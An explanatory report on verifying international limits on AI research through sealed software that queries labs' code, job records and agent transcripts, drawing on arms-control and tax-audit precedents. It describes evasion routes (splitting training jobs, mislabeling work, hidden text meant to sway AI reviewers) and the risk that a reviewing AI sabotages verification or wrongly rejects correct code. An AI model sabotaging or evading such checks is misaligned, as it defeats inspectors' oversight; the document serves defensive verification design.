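# Sealed analysis software for inspecting AI labs: asking compliance questions of code and logs without seeing them

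## Why inspectors would query an AI lab's records, and what the lab would protect

Sealed analysis software is a proposed way to inspect companies that develop artificial intelligence. An inspector and a company agree on a program, protect it against later changes, and run it inside the company on records that the inspector never sees. The program outputs only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether any job on the company's computers last month exceeded a limit on experiments. The proposal is part of a wider discussion of how governments could agree to slow or stop some kinds of AI research and check each other's compliance.

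In such an inspection, the host is the AI company, or lab, together with the state that answers for it under the agreement. The inspector is whoever has the right to check compliance, which might be an international body, a foreign government or an auditor that both sides accept. The inspector wants enough evidence to catch a host that cheats. Even a host that has not cheated risks exposing its most valuable methods, because the evidence of its compliance is in the same files.

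### What an agreement would restrict

AI research is largely a cycle of thinking of a way to build or train a model, writing the code, running it on chips and reading the results. Automated AI research hands some or all of those steps to AI systems. Scher (2026) expects in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that by the time any agreement took effect, AI systems would be doing a substantial share of the work, perhaps all of it. The fear is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can understand or control them. A rule to prevent this could ban certain lines of research whoever pursues them, cap the computing power that experiments may use, or require a person's approval before an AI system takes certain steps.

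*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) sets out a detailed draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of computing work) and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Article VIII also restricts research, because better methods would let a lab do more with the same computing power. It covers improved training methods for general-purpose systems, methods designed to escape monitoring, and better AI chips. An international body would sort this research into a controlled class, which could continue under monitoring, and a prohibited class.

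Article IX covers verification of those research restrictions and names three methods: interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organizations. The list is open-ended but does not include software queries of a lab's records. All three methods depend on people, which makes sense while a few thousand people do the research. Interviews and employment histories would reveal much less about experiments that an AI system designed and ran overnight. Scher's 2026 catalog of 28 verification methods partly fills this gap. It includes record-keeping with disclosure on request and, at the top of its list for declared organizations, AI-assisted code review that reports only findings relevant to compliance.

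By early October 2026 no government had signed anything like the draft. The closest thing to a mandate came from inside the industry. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). It did not ask for a pause. The signatories did not agree on the tools, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*: one OpenAI researcher wrote that he did not know what form they should take, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred that labs design them voluntarily before the government stepped in. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) went further on one point, calling on labs to negotiate a pacing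 framework that third parties could verify independently.

The labs have since moved toward a different kind of verification. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to embedding outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

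Embedded evaluators are the main alternative to sealed queries, and in some respects they are better. A person on site can follow up an odd answer, notice that a project seems to have left no records, and judge whether a borderline piece of work falls under a vague rule. The practice also has a long history in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American plant since 1978. Scher rates disclosure of records on request as easier to introduce than embedded auditors and probably more palatable, but weaker as evidence.

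But those inspectors work for the government of the country where the plant stands. Under Article IX the auditors would come from the United States and China, so a lab in either country could have to host an auditor appointed by the other. The draft asks for confidentiality wherever possible in the resulting reports, but Article X requires the international body to give both governments everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. A rival state could therefore read anything an auditor writes for that body.

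### What the records hold

Inspectors might catch very large training runs by counting a lab's chips and metering their electricity, but these methods work much less well for research. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developing about half of them took less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity. (The H100 is a data-center chip made by Nvidia; large AI facilities hold tens of thousands.) Even at a facility under full surveillance, an experiment that breaks a research rule may draw the same power as one that follows it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that classifying a chip's work from outside measurements such as power consumption is likely to be difficult if the host is a state trying to deceive inspectors. Whether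 an experiment is permitted depends on what the code does and why someone ran it, which is recorded only inside the lab.

Four kinds of record matter most. The first is the code repository, which holds the lab's software and a history of each change, including who made it and when. An inspector could use it to learn whether the lab adopted a new training method after the rule took effect. But the repository also contains working code for that method, which the lab would want to protect.

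A computing cluster keeps a job record for each task, showing who or what launched it, how many chips it used and how long it ran. Job records are the least revealing of the four and the easiest to query, since they consist mostly of numbers and names in fixed fields. They also support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which the host keeps a register of everything its chips did, the inspector confirms that the register is accurate, and the host then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. But a rival could still learn from them how large the next model is, when its training began and which research teams get the most chips.

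Experiment logs reveal more, because they list the settings and result of every trial, including those that failed. A competitor who saw the logs could skip the ideas that did not work.

Agent transcripts record the instructions an AI agent received, the files it opened, the commands it issued and its output. They may be the best evidence available for checking a rule about *automated* research, because a job record can show that an agent launched an experiment without showing whether a person chose the question. Transcripts can also reveal more than a lab's other records. A single one may contain source code, a table of results and a plain-English explanation of why an idea works, and perhaps a password or a customer's data.

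The methods in these records are unusually hard to protect. A trained model is hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, so a thief has to move a very large file, and a lab can watch its network for that. A method, however, may be a single line of code. For example, the residual connection, which Microsoft researchers published in 2015, made much deeper neural networks practical by adding a layer's input back to its output, which takes one plus sign in code. An expert who saw such a line on a screen for ten seconds could remember it and leave without needing a device to copy it. Scher writes that algorithmic secrets are "often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure".

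Scher estimates that the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the leading labs, so secrets stolen by an inspector would ordinarily give a lead of only a few months. An agreement that halted research would slow openly published progress, so a stolen method would stay valuable for longer. The most likely buyer would be a secret project breaking the agreement, so a leak would undermine the agreement as well as hurt the lab's business.

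Software running at a declared lab cannot find secret projects in undeclared data centers, which Scher considers the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions. It might still catch some of their results, because a covert group with few chips would be tempted to scale up its discoveries on a large monitored cluster, where a review of the training code could reveal an undeclared method.

### Managed access in chemical inspections

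Arms control has dealt with a version of this conflict. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, opens ordinary chemical plants to international inspectors, and many of those plants make legal products by processes their owners keep secret. The treaty addresses this through managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that let the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The rules are in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Part X governs challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that one member state can demand at a site in another.

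Under paragraph 48, the host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, including computers, and log off computer systems. It may limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the treaty's three lists (called schedules) or their breakdown products, so that inspectors cannot learn about the rest of a plant's chemistry from a sample. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of buildings to inspect instead of touring them all.

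The host must still allow the greatest degree of access it can, subject to its constitutional obligations, and may not use its right to protect national security to conceal a violation. Where it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern by other means. If it has shrouded an object, it must try to show that the object is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by removing part of the cover. The inspectors must begin with the least intrusive procedure they think will work, and may not keep material that proves irrelevant.

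No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so how well this would work in a real confrontation is unknown. But the treaty text published by the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, also applies the managed access rules to more routine inspections of plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The UK government explains how it reads these rules in *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms expecting a visit. A company may log off *unrelated* computer systems, but it must have ready the electronic records behind its annual declaration, including its accounting software, so that inspectors can check whether the chemicals that came in match those that were used, sold or thrown away. The guide advises firms to use managed access sparingly, because routine use looks suspicious. If missing or withheld records prevent the inspectors from balancing the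 figures, they may report an "uncertainty", which other member states will take as a sign of non-compliance, and the company may face prosecution under British law.

An AI agreement could borrow much of this, especially the host's duty to offer another way of answering the question whenever it refuses access. It could not borrow the permission to log off computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still sample tanks, pipes and residues when the computers are logged off, but an AI lab's chips look the same whatever they ran last week. Limiting the permission to unrelated systems, as the British guide does, still leaves someone to decide which repositories and transcripts are unrelated. If the host decides, it can hide evidence by calling it unrelated, and an inspector can't decide without reading the material.

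The limit on sample analysis is the more useful precedent. The host hands over the material and is protected by limits on what the analysis may reveal. Sealed analysis software applies the same idea to files by leaving the computers on and restricting the output.

### Three requirements

For that to satisfy both sides, the answer has to be correct, nothing else may leak, and the records examined must be complete.

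A correct answer requires a question that accurately reflects the rule and a program that does what both parties believe it does. A missed violation defeats the purpose of the agreement, while a false alarm puts an honest host under suspicion that it can dispel only by opening its files. Scher mentions further risks when an AI assists with the review: it might be bad at the task, try to sabotage verification, or be fooled by inputs designed to mislead it.

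Leakage is anything the inspector learns about the host beyond the compliance answer. A ban on copying files is far from enough to prevent it, because a valuable method can be so small that an error message quoting one line of code could reveal it.

Completeness is the easiest of the three to overlook. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips need about a week, or roughly 2,800 chip-hours, to perform 10^22 operations, the point at which their draft would begin to supervise training. A cluster of 1,000 H100s supplies 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the whole run could be missing from a register that left out only 0.4 percent of the month's work. A research experiment that used 10^21 operations, about the scale in Barnett's study, would account for only 0.04 percent. The software could process every record it received correctly, reveal nothing it should not, and still report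 that the lab had kept the rules even if the missing work had broken them.

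## Turning a treaty rule into a question software can answer

A treaty rule addresses governments and companies, and its wording often leaves room for interpretation. A program needs instructions that specify which files to open, what to look for in them and which result counts as a violation. A compliance question restates the rule at that level of detail, so that software can answer it from the host's records.

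Not every treaty rule can be turned into a question software can answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only rules that negotiators can specify as measurable properties of AI models, data and code. It treats whether such a rule achieves its purpose as a separate problem. A model could still be dangerous even if an inspector proved that it took fewer than a given number of operations to train. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their draft agreement. They would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that beforehand, so they use the number of operations as a proxy.

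### Counting, matching and judging

Counting questions are the easiest to automate. Job records have fixed fields, so a program can add up chips and hours, compare the total with a limit, and get the same answer every time. If the two sides disagree about the result, the dispute must be over a definition or whether the records are accurate.

A matching question asks whether something in the records appears on an agreed list. Under the draft agreement, its international body would keep a list of approved AI techniques, and training runs above 10^22 operations could use only those. Scher considers similar lists for models. An allowlist names the models that a lab's chips may run, and a blocklist names those they may not. A new model on neither list would pass a blocklist check but fail an allowlist check. Scher leans toward allowlists because it is hard to rule out that an unfamiliar model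 could carry out prohibited research.

Matching is exact only when the listed item has a fixed form. Software can tell whether two files are identical, but a training technique can appear in thousands of programs, and renaming one variable changes the file without changing the technique. The draft gets around this by requiring labs to submit their full training code before any run above 10^22 operations and having the international body approve in advance a set of small changes they may make. Software can then check whether the code that ran was the approved code with only approved changes, though somebody still has to read the code before approving it.

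Judgement questions are about what code does or what it is for. Article VIII of the draft restricts training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities" toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed to get there. No field in a job record shows whether a method would do either, and honest experts could disagree about what "significantly" means. Under the draft, a Research Controls division would interpret these boundaries when researchers, organizations or governments ask. Each ruling could make later questions a little more exact.

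### A worked example

Consider an invented rule, simpler than anything in the draft: no AI agent may launch a training job above 10^22 operations. It looks like a pure counting question. A job record might contain these fields:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Job number | 48213 |
| Launched by | agent-07 |
| Launcher type | AI agent |
| Job type | training |
| Chips | 1,000 |
| Running time | 24 hours (86,400 seconds) |
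| Operations per chip per second | 4 × 10^14 |

In outline, the program is short:

```
for each job in the period:
    operations = chips × seconds × operations per chip per second
    if launcher type is "AI agent"
       and job type is "training"
       and operations > 10^22:
           report a violation
```

For the job in the table, 1,000 × 86,400 × 4 × 10^14 comes to about 3.5 × 10^22 operations, three and a half times the limit. The program reports a violation and can leave out everything else about the job.

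The last field may be hard to fill in, because a cluster may not record how fast its chips actually ran. The draft agreement puts the top speed of an H100 at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the example assumes about 40 percent of that. If the program assumed the top speed instead, a host could not evade the limit by understating how fast its chips ran, but the program would report compliant jobs of little more than 4 × 10^21 operations as violations. Chips also run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The draft therefore counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so the program needs to know which number format each job used.

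A host could also split the job. If the agent launches ten jobs, each using the same 1,000 chips for 2.4 hours, each performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations and passes. Together they can still train the same model, because training software regularly saves a model's state in a file called a checkpoint, and the next job can resume from it. The program therefore has to add up related jobs before it compares anything with the limit:

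```
group the jobs that belong to the same training run
for each group:
    total = sum of operations over all jobs in the group
    if an AI agent launched any training job in the group
       and total > 10^22:
           report a violation
```

The first line is now the hard part. If each record names the checkpoint that a job loaded and the one it saved, the program can follow the chain and add up all ten jobs. But the agent could run ten jobs side by side on 100 chips each and merge the results, in which case the program needs a record of the merger. Or the ten jobs could be linked only by purpose, with each trying different settings for the same experiment. The draft's definition of a training run includes large-scale searches of this kind, so the program would have to count them together. To do that, it would have to rely on the host to label which experiment each job served.

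Adding up everything an agent trained in 30 days would avoid relying on labels, but an agent that ran three unrelated jobs of 3.5 × 10^21 operations each would then break the rule. The parties would also have to agree where a chain begins. If a job resumes from a model that the lab finished before the rule took effect, the whole chain might come to far more than 10^22 operations, nearly all of them legal at the time. The draft deals with this by putting any further training of older models in a separate category with a limit of 10^23 operations. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several data centers of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so the program may need to combine their records.

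The word "launch" is also ambiguous. An agent can design an experiment, write the code and leave an employee to submit the job, or it can submit the job itself through the employee's account. In both cases the job record names a person. To find out what the agent did, the program would have to connect the job with the agent's transcript, and the parties would have to decide how much human involvement is enough for a job to count as launched by a person. Someone who approves forty jobs in a minute has probably not considered any of them. The entry "training" is also just the host's description, and checking it means examining the code to see whether the job changed a model's parameters.

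So a question that at first used seven fields from one table now requires agent transcripts and source code. Each change to the question closes a loophole, but it also gives the software access to more of the material the host most wants to protect and adds another definition for the two sides to negotiate.

### AI-assisted code review

A limit of 10^22 operations would miss much of the research that an agreement might restrict, since labs developed many important methods with a tenth of that. To catch that research, the inspector has to ask what the code does. Scher proposes that an AI screen all production and research code at declared organizations, and possibly their experiment logs and research documents, and output only findings relevant to compliance. In his example, the AI reports that a piece of code implements a novel training algorithm and is therefore restricted research, without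 showing the inspector the algorithm. Scher thinks developers could adapt some of the AI tools that programmers already use to find bugs and security holes, such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot.

The parties could make the task easier by breaking it into smaller questions. The first is whether the code differs from the last approved version, and ordinary software can find the differences. The second is whether those differences affect the model's architecture, training algorithm or data preparation, all of which the draft lists among the methods used to create frontier models. A change to where the program saves its files, for example, would not. An AI would have to make this judgment, but it would only have to read a few changed lines instead of a whole repository. The third question is whether the change would make a general-purpose model significantly better or much cheaper to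 train. Experts are most likely to disagree about this one, but only some changes would raise it.

This approach has some practical support. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (2026) describes how the organizers of BOSC, a conference on open-source software for biology, used AI to screen submissions before human reviewers saw them. They concluded that good AI review depends less on the model's raw performance than on unambiguous criteria. They left every score and decision to people.

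The reviewing AI might be unskilled, easily fooled or bent on sabotage. Scher adds that inspectors would face the practical difficulty of verifying that the right review happens every time it should.

Ordinary software projects often skip reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined proposed code changes in open-source AI research projects on GitHub. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30 percent of those from the most heavily automated contributors. No treaty required these reviews, and an AI reviewer could handle far more code than a person. Still, an agreement on automated research would most need to check the highly automated projects, where reviews were least common.

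A lab could prevent skipped reviews, or at least make them visible, by setting its cluster to start a job only if a review exists for that exact version of the code. The inspector could then ask whether every job that ran has a matching review. The answer would be of little use unless the host had to commit to both sets of records in advance.

### How reliably models review code

Most tests of AI code review measure whether a model can find bugs, which is only loosely related to finding treaty violations. *ProjDevBench* (2026) ran a more relevant test, comparing an AI's yes-or-no decisions about whether code broke explicit written requirements with the majority vote of human experts. The AI agreed with the experts in 85 percent of cases. At that rate, checking 100,000 jobs at a lab would produce thousands of wrong decisions, though the same accuracy may be good enough for grading programming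 projects.

The kind of mistake also matters. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct program and one faulty one, and asked whether each program met the written requirement. In an inspection, rejecting a correct program would be a false alarm, and accepting a faulty one would be a missed violation. The models raised false alarms much more often. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs, or 36 percent, and accepted only 19 faulty ones.

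Asking for more careful review shifted the errors from accepting faulty programs toward rejecting correct ones. When Jin and Chen also told GPT-4o to explain any objection and propose a fix, it accepted almost no faulty programs from that set but rejected 451 correct ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet shifted in the same direction, but by less. In 14 percent of all the wrongful rejections, the model's main objection was that the program broke a requirement that the task did not contain. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact rates are out of date. But anyone writing instructions for a reviewing model would still have to check whether stricter wording catches more violations or just produces more false accusations.

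Comparing code with its description is a harder test and closer to an inspection, in which a host would describe its jobs and the software would check the description. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real cases in which a scientific paper and its published code did not match. Of the 22 models tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best found only 46.7 percent of them. The models had particular trouble with details that the paper left out, long inputs, and papers that were not in their training data. All three are likely in an inspection, because a host hiding a violation would leave it out of the description, the repository would be large, and a secret new method would not be in any model's training data.

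*Dude* (2026) traces part of this weakness to the direction of the search. A model that starts from the description and looks for each claim in the code will overlook anything that appears only in the code. Its system uses two AI agents, one starting from the paper and the other from the code, which discuss their findings over several rounds. This raised both the share of real discrepancies found and the share of reports that were right.

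An average score can also hide a blind spot. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models on 150 samples, and Claude Haiku 4.5 outperformed the larger and more expensive Sonnet 4.6. But the models found almost none of the inefficient database queries in the samples. This weakness is minor in ordinary code review, but in an inspection, a host that discovered such a gap could use it to hide violations.

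A host could also try to influence the reviewer directly. A language model reads the comments, documentation and notebooks in a repository along with the code, and someone can hide instructions to the model in them. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) cites a report of 18 research manuscripts with hidden text intended to sway AI reviewers, and recommends treating everything in a repository as untrusted. A reviewing program could remove text that doesn't affect what the code does, but that text may be the only explanation of why the code was written. The parties would have to weigh the value of this evidence against the risk of manipulation.

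### Why most flags would be false

Even a very good check would produce mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose a lab runs 100,000 jobs and 20 of them break a rule. The check catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the permitted jobs, a far lower false-alarm rate than any Jin and Chen measured. It would still flag about 500 permitted jobs and only 18 violations.

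| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Keeps the rule | 500 | 99,480 | 99,980 |
| Total | 518 | 99,482 | 100,000 |

Only about one flag in 29 points to a real violation, because so many permitted jobs could be wrongly flagged. For even half the flags to be correct, the check could wrongly flag at most about one permitted job in 5,500.

A second reviewer with the same error rates could help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would confirm about 16 of the 18 true flags and only two or three of the 500 false ones. But the same four kinds of false complaint were the most common in all five models that Jin and Chen tested, which suggests that two reviewing models would share many mistakes. A better second check might run the code instead of reading it again. Jin and Chen propose a similar filter. When a model rejects a program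 and suggests a fix, the filter tests both versions to see whether the fix was needed.

An inspector who picked 1,000 of the passed jobs at random and examined them perfectly would have only about a 2 percent chance of finding either of the two missed violations. Baker and colleagues write more generally that small violations may be hard to tell from statistical noise using methods based on random sampling. This is one reason they limit their proposals to very large-scale computing.

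Some jobs will not allow a confident answer. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-written code, lets reviewers answer pass, fail or unknown. It warns that "unknown" does not mean safe, and for the most important checks it treats "unknown" as a provisional fail until someone has tested the running program. An inspection would need the same rule, because otherwise a host could evade the review by making its code hard to understand.

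### What happens after a flag

With numbers like these, a flag has to start a procedure rather than count as a finding that the host broke the agreement. The two sides should agree on the steps before the first flag appears, because afterwards each will want the steps that favor it.

The easiest step is to run the check again, since a language model may give different answers to the same question. If the flag remains, the inspector can test the job itself. Scher and Thiergart describe rerunning part of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust. For the invented rule above, this could show whether the job trained a model and whether the host's record of its speed was accurate, but not whether a person or an agent decided to launch it.

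The host then gives its explanation, which might be that the ten jobs in a flagged group were unrelated experiments, or that an employee approved the launch. Where possible, the explanation should point to records that the software can check, so that the inspector gets another narrow answer without having to take the host's word or open its files.

Under the draft agreement, a government accused by another must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But if the 100,000 jobs in the example were one month's work, a single lab would generate about 17 flags a day. Technical staff would have to settle nearly all of them before any government became involved.

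If the explanation fails, the inspector needs wider access, again in stages. One reviewer acceptable to both sides might read the flagged code on the host's premises, then the related transcripts, and only then interview the people involved. Each stage would reveal more about the host's work than the original answer did. Scher similarly wants automated methods to protect privacy by default and escalate to human review only when needed.

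A government that is still not satisfied can request a challenge inspection, in which inspectors approved by both governments get access to the site within 24 hours. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year on any one country's territory, while the lab in the example would produce about 6,200 flags a year. The earlier steps would therefore have to resolve all but about one flag in 300, even if the country had no other labs.

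The draft also requires every member of its Executive Council to approve a challenge inspection. The first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own labs. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state no such veto.

An agreement must also set out what happens if the host refuses to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that an uncooperative state is hiding a violation, and they suggest that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. The inspector could then act on the host's refusal to explain flagged code without having to prove what the code did.

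## Who runs the analysis: tax inspections and financial audits on company computers

Once an inspector and a host agree on a question, one of them has to run the program that produces the answer. Tax authorities have faced the same choice since companies moved their accounts onto computers, and they use three arrangements.

In an inspector-run analysis, officials work on the company's machine. The data stay in the building, but the officials can look at them, and the company controls the machine. In a host-run analysis, the company follows the officials' written instructions and gives them the results. This reveals the least, but the officials have to trust that the company ran the right steps on the right files. The company can also give the officials a copy of its data. They can then run and repeat any analysis they like, but the company has to trust them with the copy.

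Sealed analysis software is most like an analysis that the host runs with a program it cannot alter. French and German law both provide for all three arrangements, but they differ on who should choose among them.

### How a French company makes its choice

Article L47 A of the *Livre des procédures fiscales* (2025), France's code of tax procedure, requires a company that keeps its accounts on computers to hand over its accounting entries at the start of a tax audit, in a standard format set by ministerial order. Officials may sort these entries and do calculations on them to check that they agree with the company's tax returns.

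Part II of the article covers more complex analysis, which may draw on other files, such as orders and invoices. It is the only part that gives the company a choice. Training slides in CREDAF's *Contrôle des comptabilités informatisées* (2016) trace the split between the two procedures to a law of December 2007.

The officials must first tell the company in writing what they intend to investigate. France's tax authority, the DGFiP, gave a model request in its 2012 guidance, *Contrôle des comptabilités informatisées*, which it has since replaced. In the model request, an official wants to check that the company invoiced its sales in the right financial year, so needs to compare the dates of contracts and orders with the dates of invoices. The request must be reasonably precise but need not be a full technical specification.

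In an internal note, *Bilan du groupe de travail sur le contrôle fiscal en environnement informatisé* (2017), DGFiP told officials to state the tax purpose clearly and write a separate request for each analysis. The note cited a January 2017 ruling by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, that the request must tell the company enough to make an informed choice.

The company then replies in writing, choosing an inspector-run analysis (option a), a host-run analysis (option b) or a copy (option c). According to the 2012 guidance, it may choose differently for each request.

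The law does not say how long the company has to decide. Large companies usually get five to seven days, according to *Traitements informatiques et contrôle fiscal*, a 2022 article by the business law firm CMS. Other companies often choose on the day the letter arrives, and most of the time nobody has told them that they could take longer. In 2019 the Conseil d'État accepted a seven-day limit, and in 2021 an appeal court in Lyon held that a same-day choice did not invalidate an audit. But a company can still change its choice until the time for carrying out the analysis runs out.

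### What happens under each option

If the company chooses to have the inspectors run the analysis, it must provide a working computer, the relevant data and programs, and enough documentation to understand them. The inspectors may run test data through the company's system. Companies get about seven days on average to prepare, according to CMS's article *Mise en œuvre de la procédure de traitements informatiques* (October 2020).

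The firm advises companies to lock the computer's USB ports and disc drives. For software that runs remotely, the inspector should have an account that can only read and extract the necessary data. All working files go into one folder on the computer. When the analysis is finished, the source data and intermediate files stay on the computer, and only the results leave, on paper or in a simple file.

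These precautions are close to what a lab would want, except that the inspector can read the data while working. They also leave open who extracts the data. CMS knew of no court decision on whether the company may prepare an extract or must let the inspector take it from the live system. Its lawyers thought the law favored letting the inspector take it, perhaps with one of the company's computer staff present. An AI agreement would have to specify who extracts the data, because a host that prepares the extract can leave things out.

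If the company chooses a host-run analysis, the authority sends written details of the work and a deadline. The company returns the results electronically, again in a format set by ministerial order. Since 2017, the authority has also been able to demand copies of the underlying data, which the company must supply within fifteen days. Officials can then run the same analysis themselves and compare the results.

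That power removed most of the privacy that a company gained by doing the work itself. A CMS article of September 2018, *Mise en œuvre de la procédure de traitements informatiques*, reported that companies were increasingly reluctant to run the analysis, since they might have to hand over the data anyway. The fifteen-day deadline made matters worse, because some requests go back up to six years and a company may have to restore old programs along with old data. Some requests also ask for information that the company's systems do not hold in the form requested. By 2020 the firm's lawyers thought the deadline might push companies toward letting inspectors work on company computers, where the law sets no such deadline.

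If the company chooses to hand over a copy, it has fifteen days to do so after stating its choice in writing. The company learns the names of the officials responsible for the work. If an analysis increases its tax bill, the officials must give it the results no later than when they propose the increase. They must destroy the copies before they collect the extra tax.

But the company may never see the program. In 2012 DGFiP had said that officials would explain their programs, and how they had run them, to the company. In May 2018 the Conseil d'État ruled that the authority had to disclose only the result files behind a tax increase. CMS objected that a company needs to repeat the analysis to find mistakes in it. A lab would have a stronger objection, because it also couldn't tell what else a secret program might reveal. The host of sealed analysis software therefore needs to see the code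 beforehand, or at least have someone it trusts examine it.

### When a company obstructs the analysis

Under the 2012 guidance, a company obstructs the audit if it fails to choose an option, chooses one that cannot work, cannot produce the data, or returns results that do not answer the request. It may also be at fault if an outside contractor or its own poor organization prevents the analysis. The authority can then estimate the tax and add a 100 percent surcharge. CMS described the same penalties in 2022.

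So a French company has a strong reason to keep its records in a form that software can analyze. An AI agreement needs the same incentive, since a lab could otherwise prevent the software from answering a question by storing its job records in a format nobody else can read. The estimate is also worth copying. A tax official who cannot see a shop's sales figures may estimate them from, for example, the goods it bought. An AI inspector could presume that chip-hours without usable records went into prohibited work unless the lab proves otherwise.

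For unannounced inspections, French law gives officials another way to check an analysis the company runs itself. They copy the relevant files twice on the day they arrive, as DGFiP's *Copie et emport de fichiers informatiques lors d'un contrôle inopiné* (2021) explains. They compute a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and record it in a written report. Each copy goes into a secure envelope that both sides sign. The company keeps one and the authority keeps the other.

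Later they open the envelopes together and check the fingerprints. If both copies are intact, the company still chooses who runs the analysis. But the authority may compare the company's files with its own copy, and if the company runs the analysis, officials may repeat it to check the result. Any discrepancy counts as evidence against the company. If the company's copy is lost or altered, the authority can analyze its own copy without offering a choice. A lab could accept the fingerprint fairly easily, but the second copy would put all the selected records in the inspector's hands.

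### Germany gives the choice to the authority

Section 147(6) of the German Fiscal Code sets out the same three arrangements, which German tax practice calls Z1, Z2 and Z3. The finance ministry explains them in its rules for keeping electronic books and records (the GoBD), issued in 2019 and amended in 2024 and 2025.

| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector uses the company's system | Option a | Z1, direct access |
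| Company runs the analysis to the inspector's specification | Option b | Z2, indirect access |
| Company hands over data | Option c | Z3, data handover |
| Who chooses | The company | The tax authority |

Under the GoBD, the three types of access have equal standing, and the authority decides which to use, including several in the same audit. It must exercise this discretion properly, so a company can object to a disproportionate demand but cannot insist on running the analysis itself to keep the data private.

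Direct access is read-only. The auditor can view, filter and sort data with the functions already in the company's system. With indirect access, the authority can likewise require only analyses that the existing system can perform, and the company does not have to install the authority's own program. This protects companies from open-ended programming work, but it would rule out most of what an AI inspector needs, since no lab's ordinary software includes a function for finding treaty violations.

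A company that fails to provide access in time can be charged between €2,500 and €250,000. The authority may also estimate the tax if the company does not produce its books.

German companies have more influence over which data the auditor sees. The right of access covers only records that the law requires a company to keep, and the company first decides which of its files those are. German lawyers call this *Erstqualifikation*, or first classification. Under the GoBD, if a database also contains private or professionally confidential material, the company should organize it so that the auditor can access only the relevant part. The company may restrict the auditor's account or black out individual fields. If the company hands over too much by mistake, the authority may use what it finds.

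The Federal Fiscal Court applied these limits to email in April 2025. It held that a tax office could ask a company for emails relevant to tax, but had no legal basis to demand a log of all its emails, relevant or not.

Managed access leaves open who decides which of a lab's files are unrelated to the rule. In German tax audits, the company decides first and the auditor can challenge the decision afterwards. Wrongly excluded records are easier to notice in taxation, because an auditor who sees a payment without an invoice knows that something is missing. A repository that a lab had wrongly classified as irrelevant might leave no such evidence. A sealed program could reduce the need for this sorting by reading all the repositories and reporting nothing about the irrelevant ones, but the lab would then have to trust the program with all of them.

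### Scripts in financial audits

Financial auditors usually ask a company for an extract of its general ledger, the record of every accounting entry, and run scripts on that copy with their own software. They examine the books on behalf of investors, although the company pays their fee.

A common script tests journal entries, which are the individual lines that move money between accounts. Someone who wants to inflate a company's profits can do it with a few false entries at the end of the year, and these are easy to miss among millions of genuine ones. The US fraud standard, AS 2401, requires auditors to examine journal entries for this reason. It lists warning signs such as entries in rarely used accounts, entries by people who do not normally make them, late entries with little explanation, and round numbers. A simple version of the script might look like this:

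```
for each journal entry in the year:
    if it was made after the books closed
       or the person who made it rarely makes entries
       or it has no explanation:
           list it for review
```

The script lists entries for the auditor to investigate, and most will have an innocent explanation. The auditor can look at the invoice behind each entry and ask the employee about it. In a sealed inspection, even the list could reveal too much.

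Before running the script, the auditor has to know that the extract is complete. The usual method, called a roll-forward, is to take each account's balance at the start of the year, add all the account's entries in the extract, and compare the total with the closing balance in the company's accounts.

| Account | Opening balance | Entries in extract | Expected closing balance | Reported closing balance | Gap |
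|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 300,000 | +100,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| Owed by customers | 400,000 | +150,000 | 550,000 | 750,000 | 200,000 |
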